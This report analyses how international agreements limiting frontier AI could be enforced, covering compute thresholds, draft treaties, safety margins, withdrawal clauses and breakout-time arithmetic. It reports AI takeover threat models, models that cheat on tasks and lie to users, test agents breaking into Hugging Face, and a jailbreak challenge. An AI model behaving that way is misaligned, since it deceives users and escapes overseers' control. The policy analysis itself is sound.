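# Enforcing frontier AI agreements when a single violation could be irreversible

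## Why enforcement changes when one violation could be irreversible

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These models write software, answer questions in most fields and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A frontier AI agreement is a commitment between states that limits the development or use of such systems. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several, mostly because they worry about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Some of the drafters believe a single successful violation could do harm that nobody could later repair, contain or compensate for. If they are right, several of the usual ways of holding states to treaties would stop working.

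### Compute and how to count it

Developers train a frontier model by running a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, in small steps until the model performs better on a very large body of data. Each step consists of arithmetic operations. One operation is a FLOP, and the total number used to train a model is its training compute. This total is easily confused with chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second, the number of operations a chip can perform each second.

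Computing speed is usually measured against the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion operations per second and puts the price of sixteen such chips at about $500,000. It also puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier Chinese model of 2025, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). A single H100 at full speed would need about 128 years for that. Real clusters lose time moving data between chips. If that halved their speed, a thousand H100s would take about three months and ten thousand about nine days. A training run a hundred times larger would take the same ten thousand chips two and a half years, which is why developers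 keep building bigger clusters.

Clusters of this size are hard to hide or build from scratch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts of power and notes that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. Many drafters therefore write their rules around a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The threshold is a proxy for dangerous capability, and it becomes less reliable over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, training that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 40 in five years.

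### What treaty enforcement takes for granted

A party complies when its conduct matches the rule. Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping the rules, and enforcement is whatever the parties do to deter, penalise or stop a violation. A state may comply fully even though its rivals cannot confirm it. Inspectors may film a forbidden training run, and the council that receives the film may then deadlock.

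Most treaty enforcement happens after a violation. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state that breaks an obligation must stop and make reparation. A World Trade Organization member that loses a dispute must withdraw the offending measure, and if it delays, it may offer compensation or face trade retaliation. These remedies depend on someone noticing the breach, the offender being able to undo it or compensate for it, and the parties continuing to deal with one another.

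The prospect of losing future cooperation is the main deterrent to cheating, for a reason that is standard in game theory. Suppose cheating brings a one-off gain G, cooperation is worth C a year, and the other parties would stop cooperating for good once they caught the cheat. If a state values each year at a fraction d of the year before it, the state does better by keeping the rule as long as G is less than C × d/(1 − d). When d is 0.9, a state caught cheating loses the equivalent of nine years of cooperation, a heavy penalty that the other parties can impose without a court or an army.

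States also learn from failures. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up wider inspection powers, which many states later accepted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has survived more serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the bomb outside the treaty and North Korea did so after leaving it, yet Scher and colleagues note that analysts generally credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down. The NPT would not have met the standard they set for ASI, where a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

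If a single successful violation is irreversible, the other parties have to detect it and act within the breakout time, the interval between the start of the violation and the point at which nobody can stop or undo it. Reparation is not possible afterwards, because either the harm exceeds anything the offender could pay or no one is left who can demand payment. The right-hand side of the inequality falls to zero if the violation succeeds, since the winner no longer needs the others' cooperation. The others can later punish only failed attempts, so a state that expects to succeed can discount the threat of punishment. The parties also cannot use what went wrong to revise the inspection rules.

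Most breaches of a frontier AI agreement would still be ordinary: a late declaration, a miscounted training run, a laboratory that exceeds a limit by a few per cent. Dialogue and correction suit these well, but nobody can tell in advance which breach is close to the point of no return. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement therefore forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" and presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at ASI. This provides a safety margin, but it also means treating some harmless breaches as serious ones.

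### The claimed routes to irreversible harm

The MIRI draft is mainly concerned with loss of control over ASI. It distinguishes this from cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass unemployment and AI-assisted repression, which it says humanity would probably survive. According to the draft, a sufficiently capable AI system with its own aims could permanently disempower people, either on purpose, to prevent them from building a rival system, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Nearly every step of this argument is disputed, including whether ASI is close, whether its aims would conflict with human ones, and whether people would fail to notice in time.

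**A lasting decisive advantage for one state** could arise without any loss of control. The state's ASI obeys, and the state uses it to gain a position that no rival can challenge. The harm is irreversible for the rivals, though not necessarily for humanity. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence in which any state that pursues such a monopoly on power can expect its rivals to retaliate. The most doubtful part of this scenario is that the advantage would last. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. According to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), President Trump claimed a lead of at least a year in September 2026. Either lead would become permanent only if AI sped up AI research enough to widen it, or if the leader quickly disarmed everyone else.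 No evidence so far settles whether either would happen.

**Release of model weights** is the route whose irreversibility is least speculative. Weights are a file, and once copies sit on private machines no authority can recall them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure. People dispute how much damage would follow. A released model might help its users attack computer networks or make a pathogen. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds an indirect harm: a model that can assist with AI research increases the number of actors able to do frontier development, which makes a coordinated pause harder. Scher and colleagues also observe that once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, rules on training are not enough, and governments have to control running the model too.

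### Sudden and final, or gradual and correctable

The MIRI authors base their case on the lack of a second try. Training produces a model's behaviour, and nobody can tell from the weights what the model is aiming at, so engineers test models and fix what fails. In one version of the paper, they argue that this method stops working once AI systems, singly or together, could take over if they tried. Techniques that worked on weaker systems would then get only one test on stronger ones, with no recovery from a failure. Since nobody can predict at what scale dangerous abilities will appear, they want development to halt well short of it.

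As evidence, they cite current models that users can talk out of their restrictions, and models that cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. This is good evidence about current models, but they extrapolate from it to systems able to defeat every human countermeasure, a step they say they do not fully defend. For the size of the risk, they rely on expert opinion, including a 2023 survey whose respondents had no track record on such a question. In that survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks.

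The best-known opposing case is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful applications and from adoption by people and organisations. They argue that adoption is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences, so the large effects of AI will unfold over decades and institutions will have time to respond. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" (quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply). They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, and warn that drastic interventions premised on uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. One of their examples is nonproliferation, which can leave society dependent on a few systems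 that become single points of failure.

In an interview published by O'Reilly, Narayanan supported the claim about slow adoption with figures showing that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of its paying users, had been using its more advanced reasoning models on a given day. He expects even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to follow the same pattern. The figures are relevant to harm that spreads through hospitals, banks and offices. They are weak evidence about a state laboratory that secretly trains a model and runs it on its own chips, because that laboratory needs no customers. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects slow diffusion altogether for advanced AI and predicts a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years.

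Optimists doubt catastrophe for different reasons. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues public arguments and lists ten speakers who saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, but only two who relied on the idea that gradual, human-guided development will build in controls. Doubts about timing affect when an agreement is needed, while only the argument about gradual control challenges the idea that a violation could be irreversible.

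Recent events have not settled the debate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* reports that a United Nations scientific panel saw an "unravelling" of existing safeguards in the incident. But people discovered the breach, investigated it and tightened their controls. Both camps would expect a failure by systems at that level to be correctable, as this one was.

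The two camps also answer somewhat different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. A reader can accept their median and still give the MIRI scenario a one-in-twenty chance, which would be enough to justify planning for enforcement. But a small chance of catastrophe does not justify every measure, since sabotage or force against a suspected violator could itself cause a catastrophe. Incident reporting and stronger defences make sense on either view. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also supports resilience, both to keep incidents from becoming impossible to recover from and to make emergency shutdowns of infrastructure bearable enough that leaders will order them. Scher and colleagues accept the aim of resilience but doubt that it is sufficient, because attackers may benefit from a new capability before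 defenders do.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives a different reason for restraint about enforcement. It argues that a race to ASI is so dangerous to all sides that, once political leaders understood this, the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce an agreement. Getting leaders to that understanding would be hard. According to The Tribune, Trump was still calling the broader alarm about AI a "hoax" in September 2026. A shared fear of racing would also do little to prevent accidents or to restrain groups that answer to no government.

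### The arithmetic of repeated risk

An agreement that must never fail has to hold for every capable actor every year. If each of n actors has the same independent chance p of a successful violation each year, the probability of at least one success in t years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ. For five actors over twenty years, that probability is about 63% if p is 1%, and about 10% if p is 0.1%.

| Yearly chance per actor (five actors) | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
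|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 63% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 10% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 1% | 2.5% |

The MIRI authors expect that a halt could last decades, so the right-hand columns are the relevant ones. The yearly probability, p, depends on how often actors attempt a violation and how often others stop them, and enforcement can affect both. If an actor has a 10% chance of trying in a given year and the others stop nine attempts in ten, p is 1%. Stopping ninety-nine in a hundred lowers p to 0.1%, and potential violators who know this may try less often. The chance of an irreversible outcome also depends on how many successful violations would be irreversible, which is disputed. If only one in ten would be, the 63% figure falls to about 10%.

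The formula assumes for convenience that the five actors succeed or fail independently. If they always succeeded or failed together, because one published shortcut in training methods helped all of them at once, there would in effect be a single actor, and the twenty-year risk at p = 1% would fall to 18%. But such a shortcut would also raise p itself. Suspicion has a similar effect, because a state that believes its rival is cheating has more reason to cheat. The formula also keeps p constant, although falling compute requirements would tend to raise it. If p started at 0.1% and doubled every five years, the twenty-year risk would be about 31% instead of 10%, even with no new actors.

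A record without disasters would not prove that the risk is low enough. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion for a ban on superintelligence and is encouraged that no nuclear weapon has been detonated in conflict since 1945. But even if the risk of a detonation had been 3.6% a year, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of going 81 years without one. Parties to a frontier AI agreement will have to judge its enforcement by how it performs in tests and against failed attempts to violate the agreement, because they will have too few years without disaster to learn much from.

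### Agreements in force in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no known binding agreement between states limits the development of frontier AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap training or capability. The United States and China have agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In November they added an understanding that a human should be involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Six American technology companies signed the White House Accord in September, but it is a pledge. Nothing in it legally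 compels them to change their behaviour, a former negotiator of binding security agreements with companies writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The proposal nearest to an enforceable regime is a call for the United Nations to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance. It came initially from 22 political leaders, and more than 30 had endorsed it by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The United States and China were not among the original signatories.

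## Choosing what to forbid, whom to bind and how the agreement ends

No binding limit on frontier AI exists yet, so drafters can still choose which stage between an idea and a harm to regulate: research, chips, training, the finished model's abilities, or its use. Chips and large training runs are the easiest to observe, but they are further removed from the harm. A model's abilities and uses are much closer to it, but no one can examine them until the model exists.

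### What a rule can forbid

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most set a threshold for training compute. Developers can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, and the chips it needs are physical goods from a short supply chain. But compute is only loosely linked to harm. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but this is an observed pattern, and a capable model is not necessarily harmful.

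Proposals differ on whether to count the compute used in post-training, the further training developers usually do after the main run to improve a model's behaviour or skills. Scher and colleagues cap it separately, at 10²³ FLOP, and apply that cap to any further training of a model older than the agreement. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them with public weights. An agreement cannot stop people using those models, but it can forbid large modifications. A training threshold also misses gains that come from letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, as OpenAI's o-series models do.

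A limit on chip concentrations applies before anyone starts training. Large clusters are easy to see because they fill buildings with expensive equipment, but small ones are hard to see. The same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model, so owning them is weak evidence of harm. The limit is mostly useful as a backstop that slows training on unmonitored chips. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and, by the same arithmetic, about two years to perform 10²⁴. To stop owners from passing off a large cluster as several small ones, the draft counts separate machines as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.

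Capabilities are much closer to the harm than compute is, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit them directly. They use compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Tests on a finished model have problems too. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can change the results significantly, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not believe its own tests can certify that a system is safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that if a model fails a test of some dangerous ability, it is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice make a weapon.

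States may also refuse the tests. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that inspectors can count explosives without making them less useful, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival knows about it. A military model with hacking skills would raise the same difficulty. A capability rule also takes effect only after someone has built the system the parties fear, which is an even more serious problem when a violation could be irreversible.

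Research is the furthest from the harm and the hardest to observe, since it consists largely of people thinking, writing code and running small experiments. Scher and colleagues reluctantly include it because they do not think a compute threshold would last without it. Compute requirements fall threefold each year, and a single invention can also cut them sharply. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced them by a factor of 7.2. An approach other than deep learning might need so little compute that no chip rule would catch it.

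Their draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to find forbidden research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes the research easier to find. Medium-sized training runs may use only techniques on an approved list, so an unlisted technique in such a run would be evidence of forbidden research.

The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Algorithms are easy to copy, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that software resembles speech, so regulating it could raise constitutional objections in the United States. A ban might also hold back research into how models work, which the parties would need to lift the limits safely. It is unknown how much a ban would slow the fall in compute requirements, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave that question to future work. But without some restriction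 on research, the parties would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered ordinary computers.

Deployment rules govern how people release and use a model. Regulators can observe public products fairly well, and the European Union already regulates them. Emery-Xu and colleagues think nationally enforced standards are promising for deployment, because a country that protects its citizens' privacy loses little if another does not. They expect such standards to work less well for development, where a state can gain by cutting corners. A deployment rule would also miss a laboratory that runs a model only on its own premises, which could be enough to cause irreversible harm in the loss-of-control scenario.

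### The main drafts

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The draft's notes to this article, however, describe the same band as needing a report but no approval. Negotiators would have to choose between the two, since an approval rule lets each power block the other's medium-sized projects. Parties have 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities. A technical body can exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above the 10²⁴ limit.

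An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body can change a threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If the two countries disagree, the threshold therefore stays at or returns to its old level. This is a poor default because an unchanged threshold permits more capable models each year. The agreement could instead lower the threshold on a fixed schedule unless the Council agrees to keep it unchanged.

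If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the same text, gives these decisions to a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and all the parties elect the other ten. A simple majority can make a change of threshold permanent or approve a challenge inspection, which is an inspection at a site that one party suspects. No single power could block an inspection of its own territory. But it seems unlikely that Washington or Beijing would agree to be outvoted on what it regards as a vital interest.

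Two other drafts, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, set the ban a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and require a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP. Both also limit the speed of a single cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP and relies on controlling chips, including through firmware that stops a chip working without a current licence. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the three drafts' thresholds and technical controls but not their institutions, so for these drafts the last two columns of the table below list who would operate the controls and what they could do with them.

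At the end of their review, Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the treaty's threshold, so the treaty itself contains no number. Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models during training, and separate audits of their security and management. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that the model's development paused.

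| Draft | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Limit on clusters | Who decides | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100-equivalents | US-China Executive Council, with vetoes, and a technical body | Orders to pause a run; sanctions, visa bans and export controls; disruption of ASI projects |
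| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 100 H100-equivalents; ban above about 10,000 | Licensing authority | Refusal of a licence; remote shutdown of chips |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 1,000 H100-equivalents; ban above about 100,000 | Licensing authority | Refusal of a licence; remote shutdown of chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No separate tier | No figure | Issuer of chip licences | Refusal to renew chip licences; export controls |
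| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | No figure | Threshold set by the institutes | No figure | Network of AI safety institutes | Pause in development, carried out by the state |

Training DeepSeek-R1 again, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal under the MIRI draft but legal under every other draft that names a compute threshold. The MIRI draft acknowledges that it would move the frontier backwards, and cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required its parties to scrap dozens of capital ships. The other drafts leave room for larger training runs. Scholefield and colleagues found an earlier proposal, a 2023 treaty text that Miotti also co-wrote, with a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, so published thresholds span a factor of a million.

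The Conditional AI Safety Treaty avoids the argument over numbers by relying on the institutes' judgement. The institutes would have to be convinced that a model is acceptably safe, but tests cannot yet show this. An institute may also have full access only to models from its own country, in which case each government would in effect test its own developers and ask its rivals to accept the result. China had no single official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

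### The safety margin

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. MIRI chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because it expects models below that to be safe with current methods, and it describes its figures as best guesses. The safety margin is the gap between the legal limit and the amount of compute at which irreversible harm becomes possible.

Setting the limit well below the point of danger makes most violations recoverable, so the usual methods of treaty enforcement can deal with them. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the limit is 10²⁴, a developer that exceeds it tenfold is still ten times below the danger, and the other parties can have the model deleted and tighten inspections. If the limit is 10²⁶, the same overshoot might do irreversible harm. A wide margin also gives the other parties time to notice a determined violator, though it would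 not stop one.

The margin shrinks as training methods improve. If training a dangerous system takes m times the compute limit, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the margin lasts log m / log r years. At the current estimate of r = 3, a hundredfold margin lasts about four years and a thousandfold margin about six. If controls on research slowed r to 1.5, the hundredfold margin would last about eleven years. One invention that improved efficiency as much as the transformer did would use up nearly two years of the margin at r = 3, perhaps with no warning.

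The drawback is that the ban would also cover harmless work. Under the MIRI draft, a university could not train a new model as large as some that anyone could download in 2025, unless the technical body granted an exemption. Exemptions reduce this problem, but violators could disguise forbidden training runs as exempt ones, so somebody has to check that a large run declared as medical really is medical.

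A low limit also requires watching more people. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million at 2025 prices and, running at half speed, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks. Many companies and most governments could afford that. The same cluster would need 64 years to reach 10²⁷. Most of those who could break the lower limit could not do irreversible harm that way, but if the parties get used to harmless breaches, they may be slow to react to a dangerous one. Separate tiers help because a missed report at 10²³ FLOP can then draw a milder response than a secret run at 10²⁵.

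An agreement meant to prevent irreversible violations almost certainly needs some safety margin. How wide to make it depends on how much otherwise lawful work the negotiators are willing to give up and whether enough states would still sign.

### Members and non-members

A frontier AI agreement binds states, and each state then has to control the companies and laboratories under its jurisdiction. The agreement also needs to cover the state's own projects explicitly, because governments sometimes write national security exemptions into their rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of bans on biological and chemical weapons research that still allow work on countermeasures. A similar exemption in an AI agreement would exclude secret state laboratories, the violators that other parties have most reason to fear. The MIRI draft forbids each party from conducting or permitting banned training,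 and Scholefield and colleagues want their treaty to cover military models.

The United States and China have to join from the start. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by those two, with no enforcement elsewhere, would hold only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and many governments do not recognise it as a state. It is outside the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement.

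The drafts offer other countries a mixture of benefits and exclusion. Members might get security guarantees, access to computing for permitted uses, or a share of AI's economic gains. This resembles the NPT, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and receive help with civilian nuclear energy. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) rely more on trade. They propose certifying countries whose AI rules meet an international standard. To keep its own certificate, a country might have to refuse AI products from uncertified countries and stop selling them specialised hardware. Some evidence supports this approach: research cited by Scholefield and colleagues found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms.

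Chip export limits are the strongest form of exclusion while so few firms can make advanced chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only MIRI's and Al Ramiah's drafts include export limits, out of the four drafts with numbers. MIRI's would also keep non-members from renting computing power over the internet. But this leverage may not last. American controls work partly because foreign chipmakers depend on American design software, and Emery-Xu and colleagues question how well those controls will work once others have written alternatives. A country that cannot buy chips on any terms also has a strong motive to learn to make them. It seems wiser to make membership easy and rewarding than to rely on exclusion alone.

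A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so one outside project could defeat its purpose even if every member complies. The project might cause irreversible harm directly, or it could break up the agreement long before that, because each member would fear being overtaken by the outsider and suspect the others of preparing to leave. A low threshold makes a breakup more likely, since an outsider with $31 million of chips could match any new model that MIRI's rules allow members to train. The MIRI draft therefore obliges every party to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures, possibly including force, against ASI projects in non-member states.

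### Withdrawal

Most arms control treaties let a party leave. Under Article X of the NPT, a state may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe those events to the other parties and to the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it that June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice, citing hostile American policy and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and claimed that it had only one more day to wait. Many parties have never accepted the withdrawal as valid, and the United States still treats North Korea as in violation. These objections changed little in practice. North Korea had expelled the inspectors a few weeks before it left, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

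A frontier AI agreement could avoid some of these difficulties by providing that a suspended notice lapses and the period starts again. It could also require a departing state to power off or return the chips it obtained as a member before its withdrawal can take effect. MIRI's draft allows only parties to own large AI clusters, so as written, a state that left would lose the right to run them. That would be hard to enforce if the state kept its chips. A notice period also doesn't help if a party stops cooperating without withdrawing. Russia, for example, suspended its participation in New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between it and the United States, but never withdrew.

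How much notice should a state have to give? Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months. The reasoning starts from a non-member that has just obtained enough chips to train at the agreement's limit and is beginning to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A member that gave notice when building started would be free to respond by the time the centre opened. Four months is fairly short by the standards of other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements whose notice periods other researchers had compared. (Finke's survey gives the NPT's period as six months, but the treaty text has three.)

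This protects the departing member from an outsider, but it does less to protect the remaining members from the departing one, which may already own all the chips it needs. The notice period plus the time the leaver would then need to reach the point of no return should be longer than the time the remaining members need to respond. If they would need nine months to agree on sanctions and put them into effect, and the leaver would need three months of training after its exit, they need at least six months' notice. If the leaver can make every preparation during the notice period, they may need close to nine. In either case, inspectors have to stay until the last day so that the leaver can't use the notice period to start early.

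An agreement could also leave out the right to withdraw. Finke would leave it out if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal generally doesn't allow it, unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state could still argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed, and Finke thinks the rise of a capable non-member might well count as such a change. It might be safer to include a clause that lets the members raise the limit together once they have confirmed that an outside project exists, so that nobody has to leave to respond.

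### Lifting the limits

If the agreement achieves its purpose, the parties will want to relax it. Finke calls a condition for raising the compute limit a relaxation condition, and found none in the major arms control and environmental treaties surveyed. Those treaties include rules for how a dissatisfied state may leave, but not for how to tell when their purpose has been achieved. Finke wants a condition that tracks the real level of risk, which matters most, and that is also easy to verify, leaves states some control and has worked before. No candidate does well on all four criteria.

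A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but isn't tied to risk. If AI companies expect the limits to end in a given year, they will spend the time before it preparing to race. The agreement could instead end after a run of years without AI incidents, but that record would be weak evidence about the more powerful models that would follow, and an actor who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. A panel of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments may hesitate to let it decide when they can resume development.

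Technical tests can mislead, even though they look more objective. In one test that Finke describes, people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get past an AI system's safeguards, and none obtained harmful answers to all ten test requests. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Relaxing an agreement's limits after the first result would have been premature.

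Finke proposes imposing the limits first and settling the conditions for lifting them later. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which development could safely resume. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which set up research first and left binding cuts to a later protocol. Finke reverses that order because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion.

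The weak point is the end of the five years. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions, they may agree to extend the limits for two years or let the agreement end. A deadlock would therefore seem to lift the limits even if the danger remained. The MIRI draft keeps the limits until several conditions hold, including a record of solved safety problems over many years and an established consensus that the methods for controlling ASI work. This makes it less likely that the limits are lifted too early, but a single member of the Council could keep them in place indefinitely, against the wishes of a state convinced that they were obsolete, whose only option would be to leave. For an agreement built around irreversible harm, keeping the limits in place is the better default. Regular reviews and small increases in the limits would make this easier to accept, provided that each increase left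 a margin below the estimated danger level.

### Would major powers accept such limits?

Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The ban on biological weapons is consistent with this finding, because the great powers that joined it had nuclear weapons. The NPT mainly restrains states that had no nuclear weapons and lets five others keep theirs. Emery-Xu and colleagues also observe that NPT-style inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have accepted nothing as intrusive.

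Scher and colleagues would reply that ASI is a bad weapon because it would probably destroy its owner too. Leaders who believed that would not need a substitute for it. But Scher and colleagues concede that leaders do not currently believe this, and the precedent they cite for banning a weapon in advance, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, does not help them here because armies have plenty of other ways to disable an enemy.

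The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a better counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against long-range missiles, including systems they had not yet built, and so gave up a possible military advantage. Arguably, their offensive missiles were the substitute, because each side could deter an attack that it could not block. The United States also left the treaty in 2002, once it wanted the defences. The record on inspections is more encouraging than the objection suggests. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, which both superpowers accepted because they were mutual.

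Another reply is that none of the drafts asks states to give up AI. Under MIRI's draft, armies and intelligence agencies could keep running the models they already have, and those might serve as the substitute. Raising the threshold makes this reply more convincing but reduces the safety margin. A drafter who wants the major powers to sign and also wants violations to stay recoverable will have to set a threshold that compromises between these goals.

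Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to tell which of three arrangements is most feasible: verified limits, a club of leading states that stops the technology spreading to others, or a monopoly held by one international project. A club would be the easiest to negotiate, but its members would still be free to race, so it would do nothing about an irreversible violation by one of them. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than verified limits, but it might weaken national sovereignty. A 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international ownership was never adopted. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international laboratory, so their limits would also apply to a shared project.

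## Calculating how much time a violation leaves for a response

Whatever limits the major powers accept, a state or company may break them, and the other parties then need enough time to stop it. An enforcement design works only if

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act.

Breakout time ends when nobody can stop or undo the violation. The time to detect ends when another party has evidence that something is wrong. The time to decide includes checking the evidence, arguing over it and choosing a response. The time to act lasts until the violation has stopped, which may be long after a council has voted for sanctions. If detecting, deciding and acting take 79 days in total and breakout takes 60, the response comes 19 days too late.

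The inequality also affects whether anyone attempts a violation. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a state may rush to build superintelligence if it believes it can finish before others stop it.

### How nuclear inspectors count the time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used a similar calculation for decades. It starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear weapon, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency then estimates the "conversion time", how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon.

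The conversion times in the table below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and the timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition. The goals are target times for detecting that a state has diverted a significant quantity, and inspectors use them to plan how often to visit.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
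| The same materials in fresh compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built its secret workshops, tested its methods and made all the non-nuclear parts. The goals can be longer if the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared material.

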